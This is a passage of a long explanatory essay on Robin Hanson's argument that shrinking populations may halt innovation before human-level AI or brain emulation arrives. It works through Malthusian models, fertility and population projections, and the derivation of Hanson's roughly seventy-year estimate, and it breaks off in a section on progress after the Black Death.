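# Will human-level AI or brain emulation arrive before innovation stops?

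## The question and the ideas it rests on

Economists use "innovation" to mean new ideas and methods that let an economy produce more from the same inputs. Most long-run growth in incomes comes from innovation, and so far people have done almost all of it. But birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and demographers expect world population to peak this century and then shrink. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that innovation will slow as the population shrinks and nearly stop, perhaps for centuries, which he calls an innovation pause. Machines that can do the work of the missing people could prevent the pause if they arrive first.

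Hanson starts from the rough regularity that the world innovates at a rate proportional to the size of its economy. A growing economy has more people, money and tools for innovation each year, while a shrinking one has fewer resources, including for the research that might produce human-level AI or brain emulation. Delays are therefore more serious than in an ordinary forecast. A ten-year delay in Hanson's shrinking world could put a technology out of reach for many generations, rather than just making it ten years late.

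Other economists have compared the same two possibilities. GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, with the two growth economists, was subtitled "Artificial Intelligence Explosion or an Empty Planet?". In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy weighs harder scientific progress and slower population growth against the prospect of machines that invent.

Two kinds of machine could do what Hanson's argument requires. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, at a cost that makes it worth using. Cost matters because a machine that did a chemist's job for ten times a chemist's pay would barely change the number of working chemists. Whole-brain emulation means a computer model of a particular brain that is accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson calls an emulated person an "em", and his book *The Age of Em* describes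 an economy that runs on them. He told Info-Tech Research Group in an interview that he still sees a substantial chance that emulations will be the first AI to reach human level.

With human-level AI or brain emulation, innovation would no longer depend on the number of humans. A human researcher takes some twenty-five years to raise and educate, and the supply of researchers depends on how many children people chose to have a generation earlier. The supply of machine researchers would depend on factories, computer chips and electricity. Firms could add more of them as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, so the economy and its research could keep growing while the human population fell.

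The order also affects living standards, and either order could lead back to poverty. If human-level AI or brain emulation comes first, output might grow very fast, but the number of software workers might grow even faster. If innovation stops first, output per person loses its main source of growth, and any later rise in population would reduce incomes. Both possibilities are versions of an old argument that population can grow faster than output and so lower incomes.

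### Malthusian dynamics

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. The economic historian Gregory Clark sets out a modern version of its argument in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*. It assumes only that birth rates rise with living standards, that death rates fall with them, and that living standards fall as population grows, because the amount of land is fixed. Clark illustrates the last assumption with a farmer who has fifty acres. Working alone, the farmer does best by grazing cattle. With a second worker he can keep milk cows, with more he can plough for grain, and with still more he can tend the land as a garden. Each added worker raises output, but by less than the one before.

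Under these assumptions, income tends towards what economists call subsistence, the level at which births equal deaths. People at subsistence in this sense need not be hungry. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition incomes were at subsistence on both dates. Yet Clark estimates that a farm labourer's daily wage was worth eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650, though two pounds a day would have kept him alive and fit for work.

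In a small example of the mechanism, a valley has a fixed amount of land, and each person needs ten sacks of grain a year for the population to replace itself. The population grows when people get more than that and shrinks when they get less. A hundred people live there and harvest 1,000 sacks a year. The harvest rises with the square root of the population, so four times as many people would bring in only twice as much grain. Then someone invents a better plough, which raises the harvest by a fifth whatever the population.

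| Stage | People | Harvest (sacks) | Sacks per person | Population then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the plough | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 | holds steady |
| Just after it | 100 | 1,200 | 12.0 | grows |
| Some generations later | 121 | 1,320 | 10.9 | grows |
| In the end | 144 | 1,440 | 10.0 | holds steady |

The valley ends up with 44% more people, none of them richer than their great-grandparents were. Everyone lives better for a while before that, and the length of this period matters a good deal.

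### The general condition, and the escape from it

A single invention loses its effect on incomes. A steady stream of inventions may not. In the valley, income per person grows at the rate of technical progress minus the rate of population growth multiplied by land's share in production. Writing *g* for technical progress, *n* for population growth and *α* for land's share, the growth of income per person is

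*g* − *αn*.

The square-root rule corresponds to a land share of one half, the value Deseau (2023) assigns to preindustrial England in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*. At that share, population growth of 10% a century cancels the income gains from technical progress of 5% a century. DeLong gives almost exactly these rates for the world before 1500 in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*.

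Fixed land is therefore only one case of the general condition for Malthusian dynamics, which is that population can grow faster than output. If it can, and people (or any other workers) keep multiplying as long as they earn more than subsistence, income per person falls back toward subsistence. Income can stay high if output grows faster than population can, or if prosperity does not lead to more births.

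Incomes broke out of stagnation after about 1800 because productivity began to grow faster and then land became less important. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate English productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. They find no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of about 2% a decade until 1800 and about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Coal and steam reduced the need for land, because producing energy no longer took up fields and forests. They estimate that land's share was 0.22 by 1860.

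The formula gives a rough estimate of how much difference this made. England's population grew by about 10.4% a decade between 1740 and 1860. With a land share of one half, that lowers income growth by about five percentage points a decade, far more than productivity growth of 2% could offset. With a share of 0.22, it lowers income growth by a little over two points, and productivity growth of 5% more than offsets that. Wages roughly followed this pattern, and Clark dates sustained gains only from the 1820s.

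Fertility fell afterwards. As countries grew richer, their death rates fell and then, contrary to Clark's first assumption, their birth rates fell too, a sequence demographers call the demographic transition. The fall in fertility may not have been necessary for the escape. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that at the land share of 1860, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages eighteenfold even if population had kept responding to income as before. But that result requires productivity growth to continue. If innovation stopped, the only remaining protection for incomes would be that people have fewer children than they can afford, and whether that would last depends partly on the groups that still have large families.

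### How tightly the trap held earlier societies

In support of the model, Clark claims that the average person in 1800 lived no better than people had in the Stone Age. He also points out that before 1800 women raised on average just 2.005 children to adulthood. Many historians and economists think he overstates the case.

In *The Malthus delusion*, a review of Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms*, Persson (2008) objects that people before 1800 chose when to marry and how many children to have, and had no reason to have more children every time their income rose. He also cites income estimates well above the minimum: at least twice subsistence in the Roman empire, and about three and a half times subsistence in England in 1688. These figures are weaker evidence against Clark than they appear, because Persson compares incomes with the cost of staying alive, while Clark compares them with the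 income at which births equal deaths. The growth of towns is harder for Clark to explain. Persson calculates that if the urban share of a population rises from 5% to 20%, as it did in parts of Europe, each farm worker must produce two to three times as much food as before.

Persson also makes a stronger, theoretical point. With the economist Peter Skott, he built a model that keeps Malthus's assumptions but lets technology improve slowly but steadily. Income then settles permanently above subsistence, at the level where population grows just fast enough to cancel the improvement. Clark's result appears only when improvements come as isolated events. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of incomes raised English population growth by only three to six percentage points a decade. In the valley, progress of 2% a decade needs population growth of 4% a decade to cancel it, and on those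 estimates the population would grow that fast only with incomes between 1.6 and 2.5 times subsistence.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly a shock's effect on population or incomes fades. Economists measure this by a half-life, the time it takes for half the effect to disappear. Bouscasse and colleagues put it at more than a hundred years for England before industry. Deseau gets 112 years for England, with a range of 64 to 230 under other plausible assumptions. Across a large set of economies he most often gets around 120 years, though under fifty in Spain. A 2019 study by Jakob Madsen and colleagues, however, found half-lives of only one to three decades in seventeen countries. A column on VoxEU presents that work as an answer to earlier research, which had found that population responded too weakly to hold wages down. Deseau objects that Madsen's team filled gaps in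 the historical record by interpolation, whereas he used the figures as the original sources give them. The slow estimates look more believable, if only because populations adjust through marriages, births and deaths, which takes generations.

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, accepts that population pressed on resources in the past. But he argues that a better technique or wider trade could open up "headroom" that lasted for centuries, often until a plague, an invasion or another improvement changed the situation. He adds that a society whose grain ration had fallen back to its old level might still have gained tiled roofs, cheap pottery and clean water.

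The mechanism still operates despite this. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, largely because of plague, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. But the evidence suggests that human populations take centuries to grow enough to cancel a gain in wages. They take that long because people reproduce slowly, and there is no reason to expect the same delay with workers that a computer can copy.

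### Slower innovation, no innovation, and loss

Hanson's claim that innovation "grinds to a halt" needs careful reading, because three things could happen to a shrinking economy's technology. Innovation could slow but still add something each year. It could stop, leaving methods as they are. Or people could lose the ability to do things they once did, which economists call technological regress.

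In an earlier post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson reasoned that an economy at some fraction of its peak size would innovate at no more than that fraction of its peak rate. A reader objected that this describes innovation slowing, not stopping. The reader is right about any given year. If the economy halved every sixty years, innovation would still run at half its peak rate after sixty years and at about a tenth after two centuries. Hanson's claim is about the long run, in which the rate falls towards zero and the total innovation still to come is finite. He cites a model by Chad Jones in which technology approaches a ceiling and consumption per person levels off while the population shrinks.

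Regress would be worse, and it needs a separate argument. Hanson supplies part of one in the same post. Many modern methods are profitable only at large scale, so a smaller economy would lose some of them. People would also patch or abandon old complex systems that a growing economy would have replaced. After the Black Death, a smaller English population was richer, as the Malthusian model predicts. But after the western Roman empire broke up, population and incomes both fell, and Persson thinks that Europe probably did not regain Roman income levels until the end of the Middle Ages. The contrast suggests that fewer people on the same land live better only if they keep the tools, trade and organisation that made the land productive.

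Hanson's figure of about seventy years, which people often use to stand for his whole argument, concerns only the slowing of innovation, not regress. It is one result of one model, in which he assumes that the world economy grows as before for another thirty years and then begins to shrink. A short formula converts the doubling time of the growth and the halving time of the decline into an amount of innovation. A halving time of sixty years gives 73.3 years' worth of innovation, thirty years gives 58, and a hundred and twenty gives 91.9, so his range is roughly sixty to ninety.

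Each of these years is the amount of innovation the economy would achieve in a calendar year at its past rate of growth, so at half that rate it takes two calendar years. The "~2097" that Hanson writes beside his central figure is the date by which an economy that never stopped growing would have made that much progress, not the date when innovation ends. In the shrinking economy, progress comes ever more slowly. On his central assumptions, an invention fifty years' worth of innovation away would take a little over sixty calendar years to reach, and one seventy years' worth away would take about two hundred. One eighty years' worth away would not arrive until the economy grew again.

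## When world population will peak and how fast it may fall

Hanson assumes that the world economy will grow for another thirty years and then halve every sixty years. Both assumptions depend heavily on births. Forecasters disagree by about three decades on when population will peak, and even more about how low fertility will go afterwards.

### The projections

Most discussions start from the UN Population Division's projections. The latest edition as of October 2026, *World Population Prospects 2024*, projects in its central scenario that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly. It puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80%, up from the UN's figure of about 30% a decade earlier. The uncertainty is wide even for 2050, for which the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a range from 8.9 billion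 to more than 10 billion, based on fertility rates between 1.61 and 2.59 children per woman.

Several other projections have an earlier and lower peak. The Conversation's *Australians are having fewer babies* cites one from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project on health and population. The editorial *Peak human* gives a scenario in which present trends last ten more years before the UN's assumptions take hold. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) project the earliest peak.

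| Projection | Peak population | Peak year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations, central projection | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| Global Burden of Disease study, from The Conversation | 9.73 billion | 2064 |
| *Peak human*, ten more years of present trends | 9.6 billion | 2065 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 |

Not all other projections are lower than the UN's. The US Census Bureau expects as many as 10.23 billion people by 2060, according to figures that RZN.info (2026) took from an Axios report. This is nearly the UN's projected maximum, but two decades earlier.

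The UN's projections differ from the lower ones mainly in what they assume about countries where fertility is already low. The UN assumes that fertility in many of these countries will level off or rise, and that the steep declines in high-fertility countries will slow. *Peak human* calculates that delaying that change by ten years lowers the peak by 700 million people and makes it come about nineteen years earlier.

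*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts from the UN, the Global Burden of Disease study and a new machine-learning model for 130 countries and territories, and shows that they diverge even by 2038. In 2023, 44 of these places had a fertility rate below 1.5. The UN expects nine of them to climb back to 1.5 or more by 2038. In the machine-learning forecast none do, although their fertility rises slightly on average. Among another 43 places with moderately low fertility, the UN expects seven to drop below 1.5, compared with fourteen in the machine-learning forecast.

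Recent birth counts support the lower projections. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compared the UN's figures with registered births in 37 countries that have more than a million people and birth records the UN considers at least 90% complete. Registered births were about 1.65 million, or 9.3%, below the UN's projections, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Türkiye shows a similar gap. The UN projected about 1,046,000 births there for 2026, but the national count for 2025 was 895,374, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*.

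This is good evidence that the UN starts from too high a level in those countries, but they make up only a small part of the world. The size of the shortfall implies about 17.7 million projected births in those countries, compared with more than 130 million births a year worldwide. Few countries in sub-Saharan Africa keep such complete records, and future population growth depends on Africa more than anywhere else.

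### Whether the world is already below replacement

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. The UN's central projection has fertility falling below replacement around 2050. Most of this disagreement is about what fertility rate counts as replacement. The usual figure of 2.1 births per woman suits a country where nearly all girls survive to adulthood. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* shows the calculation. In Britain, women need 2.06 births to have one daughter on average, and 98% of girls reach childbearing age, so replacement is 2.06 / 0.98, or 2.1. For the world, the figures are 2.08 births and 94%, so replacement is 2.21.

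The same article estimates actual world fertility at 2.18, a little below that threshold, while the IMF estimates 2.24. These margins are small compared with the errors in the world's birth records. Fernández-Villaverde has given two different dates for the crossing, 2023 in an interview for Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* and 2025 in his essay *The Luxury of Children* (2026). The exact year matters much less than whether fertility keeps falling.

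*Terra Incognita* fits a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. The model splits each country's fertility into a trend common to all countries, which each may follow more or less closely, and a remainder specific to that country. The common trend peaked in 1978 and has declined since, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the country-specific trends now drive the decline in fertility. Of these, 219 are falling and none is levelling off. The decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, whom forecasters had expected to keep average fertility up.

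The model describes the past but does not explain it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, and conjecture that the cause is "modernity itself". They suggest that in a society of large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is a heavy burden and having no children has few drawbacks. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen says that the 1978 peak makes him think of the delayed effect of birth control. Unless we know why fertility fell, we can't be very confident about where it will stop.

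Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's argument about whole numbers is more secure, because it is only arithmetic. Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) gives their example of a hundred women. Fifteen have no children, ten have one, sixty have two, ten have three and five have four, so the average is 1.8. If instead 26 have none, 23 have one, about 46 have two, five have three and nobody has four, the average falls to 1.3, yet three quarters of the women have as many children as before. A country can therefore move from mildly low to very low fertility without most people changing their behaviour. Fertility could rise in the same way, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick know of nothing in an economy that pushes it back towards 2.1.

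### Whether low fertility recovers

The total fertility rate can mislead because it adds the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year. If women who want two children start having them later, births fall for several years and then recover, though every woman still ends up with two. Demographers call this a tempo effect. They avoid it by using the cohort rate, which is the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years.

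Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, use cohort rates to conclude that fertility is likely to stay low for a long time, though they acknowledge that future birth rates are uncertain. They report that where cohort rates have fallen low, none has since rebounded. More women are childless, and those who do have children have fewer. They also argue that policies to encourage births can have a large effect on annual fertility figures without much changing the number of children women have over their lives. The main weakness of this evidence is that it can't yet cover women now in their twenties and thirties, because a cohort's final rate isn't known until its women are in their late forties. It also includes only a few generations at very low fertility.

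There is some case for a rebound. Today's low rates must be partly a tempo effect, so the annual rate should rise a little as women finish postponing births. South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, though only to about 0.8. Mikko Myrskylä and co-authors went further in 2009, reporting that fertility had turned upwards again in the most developed countries. Fernández-Villaverde's observation that women in many rich countries now have more children than women in many poor ones gives this some support. But he and Norrick think that even in northern Europe, with its more equal family arrangements, fertility might only hold at about 1.5. Weil (2023), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, points out that low fertility has lasted so long in some countries that it "clearly is not a passing phenomenon".

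Policy seems able to prevent the lowest fertility rates but not to bring fertility back to replacement level. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation modelled a world where governments give families much more support. BioEdge (2026) reports that 30 countries and territories in that scenario would have fertility below 1.3 in 2100, compared with 94 in the institute's most likely scenario. Most countries would still be below replacement. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025.

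Groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population over several generations. This may be the best reason to expect an eventual recovery, though it would be slow. For the rest of this century, the evidence suggests that fertility will settle below replacement, though how far below is less certain. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that it will be near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and 1.8 only in very religious societies.

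### How long a population takes to halve

Differences between these rates look small but matter greatly over time. Suppose that women have *F* children each and that replacement is 2.1. Each generation is then *F*/2.1 times as large as its parents' generation. If a generation lasts *G* years, *t* years contain *t*/*G* generations, and a population that starts at *P*₀ becomes

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × (*F*/2.1)^(*t*/*G*).

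The halving time *H* is the value of *t* at which the population reaches half of *P*₀. Taking logarithms gives

*H* = *G* × ln 2 / ln(2.1/*F*).

Türkiye's fertility rate was 1.42 in 2025. Dividing the replacement rate of 2.1 by 1.42 gives 1.479, whose natural logarithm is 0.391. Multiplying a generation of thirty years by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives 20.8. Dividing 20.8 by 0.391 gives a halving time of 53 years.

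| Fertility rate | Where it applies | Each generation as a share of its parents' | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | South Korea, 2024 | 36% | 20 years |
| 1.05 | half of replacement | 50% | 30 years |
| 1.20 | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's guess for Latin America | 57% | 37 years |
| 1.42 | Türkiye, 2025 | 68% | 53 years |
| 1.48 | matches Hanson's central halving time | 70% | 59 years |
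| 1.80 | their guess for very religious societies | 86% | 135 years |

The halving time given by the formula is most sensitive to fertility near replacement. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* notes that a population with a fertility rate of 1.7 could halve several generations sooner than one at 1.9. The formula gives 98 years at 1.7 and 208 years at 1.9. With the Spectator's current world figures, a fertility rate of 2.18 and a replacement level of 2.21, halving would take about 1,500 years. Population hardly shrinks when fertility is just below replacement, so Hanson's argument needs fertility to fall much lower and stay there.

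If output per person stayed constant, Hanson's halving times for the economy of 30, 60 and 120 years would correspond to world fertility rates of 1.05, 1.48 and 1.77. The central value is plausible but fairly low. Think Global Health's *Global fertility rate continues fall* reports a forecast that sub-Saharan Africa will have 54% of the world's births in 2100, at a fertility rate of about 1.8. By rough arithmetic, the rest of the world would then have to average about 1.2 for the world rate to be 1.48. That is close to what Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect for Latin America, and well below what they hope for in northern Europe. For the economy to halve every 30 years, fertility across the whole world would have to be about as low as it is in East Asia now.

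The assumed generation length matters less. With generations of 27 years, every halving time would be a tenth shorter. The formula also assumes constant birth and death rates, no migration and a stable age distribution. The age distribution will not be stable for decades.

### Why population keeps growing, and who peaks first

After fertility drops below replacement, population keeps growing for a time because births still exceed deaths. The women reaching childbearing age come from the larger generations born earlier, so births stay high even though each woman has fewer children than her mother did. Deaths occur mostly among old people, whose generation was smaller. Demographers call this population momentum, and rising life expectancy prolongs it.

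In a simplified example, everyone in a country lives to ninety and women have their children at about thirty. The generation under thirty today is the largest ever. The next will be 90% as large, and each later one will be 70% as large as the one before, roughly the ratio that a fertility rate of 1.48 produces.

| Years from now | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
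| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| 30 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 250 |
| 60 | 63 | 90 | 100 | 253 |
| 90 | 44 | 63 | 90 | 197 |
| 120 | 31 | 44 | 63 | 138 |

The number of young people is at its peak today. The number of working-age people will peak in thirty years, and the total population in about sixty. The last of the population growth will come entirely from old people.

Thailand has followed much the same course. Its fertility fell below two births per woman in the early 1990s, but Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* lists it among countries whose populations may have begun to shrink only recently. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, counts 121 countries and territories with fertility at or below replacement. It expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now, according to BAQ.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* In India, Mexico,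 Nepal and the Philippines, about a quarter of the population is under fifteen.

Global births have probably already peaked. Daily Citizen's *Global Population Has Passed ‘Peak Child’* quotes the McKinsey Global Institute, which puts the peak at 146 million births in 2012. The Conversation puts it at about 142 million in 2016, and adds that the number of children aged six to eleven peaked in 2023. The number of 25-year-olds should therefore peak between about 2037 and 2041, 25 years after births did. That is more than forty years before the UN expects total population to peak, and at least fifteen years before Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to.

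New researchers are mostly young people, so the number of new researchers could begin to fall while the world's population is still growing. In the more developed regions, the number of young people has been declining since about 1980. The UN expects it to keep rising for a few more decades in the less developed regions, where better schooling could still turn a larger share of each generation into scientists and engineers.

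## How the seventy-year figure is calculated

Hanson's estimate of how much innovation is left depends on how fast the world economy has grown, when it will peak, and how fast it will then shrink. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, roughly the average since 1980. In its central case, the economy peaks thirty years from now and then halves every sixty years. The formula that combines these numbers also relies on an assumption about how innovation works, which matters as much as any of them.

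### Innovation and the size of the economy

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson explains why he ties innovation to the size of the economy. People try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, so the remaining ideas get harder. But people in a richer world have better tools and more knowledge, so they can pursue ideas more easily. Growth has been roughly exponential apart from rare jumps to much faster growth, so Hanson infers that these two effects roughly cancel. Each year people find about the same number of typical innovations, and each innovation raises the value of a typical industry by about the same percentage.

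That steady pace depends on economic growth. Next year's innovations will take more work than this year's, and people can do the extra work because the economy will be larger. To capture this, Hanson measures the innovation in any period by the economy's total output in that period. In an economy twice the size of today's, a year of normal progress takes twice as much output as it does now. Progress therefore slows if the economy stops growing, and slows more if it shrinks.

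Hanson also assumes that growth switches to decline all at once, and that the decline then continues at a constant rate forever.

### Deriving the formula

Let *Y* be the economy's yearly output at the peak, *D* its past doubling time and *H* its future halving time. If the economy kept growing, its output *t* years after that date would be *Y* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Its total output over *T* years would be

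*Y* × (*D*/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1).

In the shrinking economy, output after *t* years is *Y* × 2^(−*t*/*H*). Each halving time contributes half as much output as the one before, so the total stays finite even if the decline never ends. It comes to

*Y* × *H*/ln 2.

Hanson asks how long the growing economy would take to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. Setting the two totals equal removes *Y* and ln 2 and leaves *D* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) = *H*. Solving for *T* gives his formula:

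*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

In the central case, *H*/*D* is 60/23.9, or 2.51. Adding one gives 3.51, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.81. Multiplying that by 23.9 gives 43.3 years' worth of innovation after the peak, and adding the thirty years before the peak brings the total to 73.3. If the halving time is 120 years instead of 60, the formula gives 61.9 after the peak and 91.9 in total. If the halving time is 30 years, the figures are 28.0 and 58.0.

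In the central case, total output after the peak equals 86.6 years of output at the peak level. The growing economy would produce that much in half the time, because by the end of that period it would have grown to three and a half times the peak level.

Under the rule in Hanson's earlier post, innovation falls only in proportion to the size of the economy, so the 86.6 years of peak-level output would yield 86.6 years' worth of innovation, and the total would be about 117 years. That rule is only an upper limit, so the posts don't contradict each other. But his central figure rises by more than half if ideas stop getting harder to find as output accumulates.

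### Converting to calendar time

To find out when a particular invention would arrive, we can add up the shrinking economy's output over *t* years instead of over all future time. The progress made since the peak is then

*D* × log₂(1 + (*H*/*D*) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*H*))).

Suppose the peak is thirty years away and human-level AI is fifty years' worth of innovation away. The economy completes thirty years' worth before the peak, which leaves twenty. In the central case the formula reaches twenty when *t* is 32.5, so the AI arrives 62.5 years from now. The table gives arrival times for other amounts of innovation, with the same peak date.

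| Innovation needed (years' worth) | Halving time 30 years | Halving time 60 years | Halving time 120 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | year 73 | year 63 | year 59 |
| 60 | never | year 100 | year 86 |
| 70 | never | year 208 | year 129 |
| 74 | never | never | year 155 |
| 90 | never | never | year 505 |

"Never" here means not until the economy grows again, which Hanson expects to happen eventually. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that isolated groups with many children, such as the Amish, will make world population rise again after several centuries.

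A small error in estimating the difficulty of AI leads to a large error in its estimated arrival date. In the central case, AI arrives 37 calendar years later if it requires sixty years' worth of progress instead of fifty, and more than a century later still if it requires seventy. Sixty years after the peak, the economy is half its peak size, and the world has made 28 years' worth of progress since the peak. An economy that had kept growing for 28 years would be 2.26 times the peak size, and the shrinking economy needs 4.5 years to match one year of that output. A year's worth of progress therefore takes 4.5 calendar years, rather than the two that halving the economy alone would imply.

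These dates apply to a finished product that people can afford. Hanson says that after someone works out the basic concept, engineers must solve many practical problems, producers must bring the cost down through experience, and regulators must approve the product. A laboratory demonstration just before the peak could therefore leave decades of work for a shrinking economy.

### How much each input matters

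The date of the peak matters most in the formula, because each year of delay adds a full year's worth of innovation. Hanson's dates vary. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he expects the decline to start in about forty years, which would raise his central total to 83 years. Demographers' dates for the population peak vary more. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it thirty years away, while the UN puts it 58 years away, in 2084, according to the IMF's magazine, F&D (2025).

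The halving time matters less because it appears inside a logarithm. Doubling it always adds less to the total than one doubling time of the old economy, about 24 years. Even a halving time of 1,500 years, which matches The Spectator's estimate of current world fertility, gives a total of only 173 years if the peak is thirty years away.

Hanson made a small mistake in one of his halving times. He pairs a fertility rate of 1.68 with a halving time of 120 years, which is correct only if replacement fertility is 2.0, but his other two halving times use 2.1. With 2.1 throughout, a rate of 1.68 gives a halving time of about 93 years, and the total falls from 92 to 85.

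He also takes a generation to be thirty years in this calculation but 25 in another passage, which the blog post *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes. Using 25 here would shorten the central halving time to fifty years and lower the total to 69.

The next table applies the formula to three of the projected population peaks, counting from 2026 and assuming that the economy peaks when population does. The entries are total years' worth of innovation.

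| Projected peak | Fertility 1.05 (halves in 30 years) | 1.48 (60 years) | 1.68 (93 years) | 1.80 (135 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2056 | 58 | 73 | 85 | 95 |
| *Peak human*, 2065 | 67 | 82 | 94 | 104 |
| United Nations, 2084 | 86 | 101 | 113 | 123 |

The more plausible combinations pair an early peak with a short halving time or a late peak with a long one, because lower fertility makes population both peak earlier and shrink faster. The realistic range is therefore wide, from around 60 to more than 120 years. The UN's dates seem to refute Hanson's claims that better demographic estimates "just can't change the overall answer by that much" and that we should expect no more than a century's worth of innovation.

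But the table overstates the totals, as Hanson acknowledges, because a real economy would slow before it peaked. Suppose growth starts to slow now, falls steadily to zero at the peak, and keeps falling at the same pace until the economy is shrinking at its long-run rate. With a peak in thirty years and a halving time of sixty, the total drops from 73 to about 64. With the UN's peak and a fertility rate of 1.80, it drops from 123 to about 99. So even under the UN's projection, the total stays just within Hanson's limit of a century, but only if growth slows this early.

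Assuming a shorter past doubling time slightly lowers the total years' worth of innovation but increases the amount of progress that total represents. The world economy has doubled about every twenty years since 1961, and using that figure gives a central total of exactly seventy years. Seventy years at that pace would multiply the economy about elevenfold, compared with eightfold for 73 years at the slower pace.

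Hanson mentions two other effects that would lower the total, but leaves them out. Young people innovate more, and there will be fewer of them. Innovation is also probably lower in Africa, the last region with high fertility, so late population growth there may add less innovation than the same growth elsewhere.

### If output falls more slowly than population

Hanson uses population as a stand-in for the size of the economy, and admits that the match is rough. He expects output to fall more slowly than population at first, while innovation is still high, and then faster than population as the shrinking economy loses the savings of large-scale production.

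The Hoover Institution's *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2024) tests a standard growth model on ageing economies, using each country's actual growth in working-age adults. The model matched the path of output per working-age adult in most of the economies studied, which suggests that the number of workers is a better guide to output than total population. The number of workers will peak before total population does, which favours Hanson, but output per worker can keep rising. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) similarly shows in theory that output can do better than a shrinking population if research has a strong enough effect on productivity, though output may still fall.

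A variation on Hanson's formula shows how much this could add. Suppose that half of past growth came from having more people and half from higher output per person, and that output per person depends on innovation. Output per person must then rise with the square root of all the output so far. The formula for progress after the peak becomes

*T* = 2*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/(2*D*)).

If population peaks in thirty years and then halves every sixty, this gives 56 years' worth of innovation after the peak instead of 43, for a total of 86. The economy peaks nine years after population does, when it is only about 1% larger than at the population peak. By the time population has halved, the economy is 19% smaller than at that peak. Output per person eventually levels off at about 2.3 times its level at the population peak, and from then on the economy shrinks as fast as the population.

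The more of past growth we attribute to output per person, the closer the progress after the peak comes to 86.6 years' worth, the same limit that Hanson's earlier rule gives. Rising output per person could therefore raise his central figure by up to about 43 years' worth without removing the limit, though an increase of about 13 looks more realistic.

### Better institutions

One reader of Hanson's post replied that innovators with much better institutions could achieve more than today's innovators, even with a tenth of today's population. Hanson's main answer, already given in the post, is that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, a podcast interview, he adds that countries promote innovation partly because they fear falling behind their rivals. He expects that fear to weaken once innovation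 slows everywhere, and governments to prioritize other things.

The failure of past efforts is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because nobody knows how much better the best possible institutions would be. The formula shows what they would have to achieve. If reforms at the peak doubled the innovation obtained from a given output, the central total would rise from 73 to 92, and a tenfold improvement would raise it to about 142. The limit would disappear only if innovation per unit of output improved by about 1.2% a year for as long as the economy kept halving every sixty years.

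*Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, reports that innovation per researcher appears to be dropping. Researchers are older on average, take longer to learn what others already know, and need more collaborators to add to it. Some of this is because ideas are getting harder to find, which Hanson's formula already includes. The ageing of researchers and a growing dislike of risk, which the paper also describes, are additional problems. Institutional reform might therefore add a few decades' worth of innovation, but a permanent improvement of 1.2% a year would be unprecedented.

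### Progress after the Black Death

One argument that innovation doesn't depend on population size is that Europe had the Renaissance after the Black Death instead of stagnating. *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that workers who survived the plague gained more freedom as well as higher wages.

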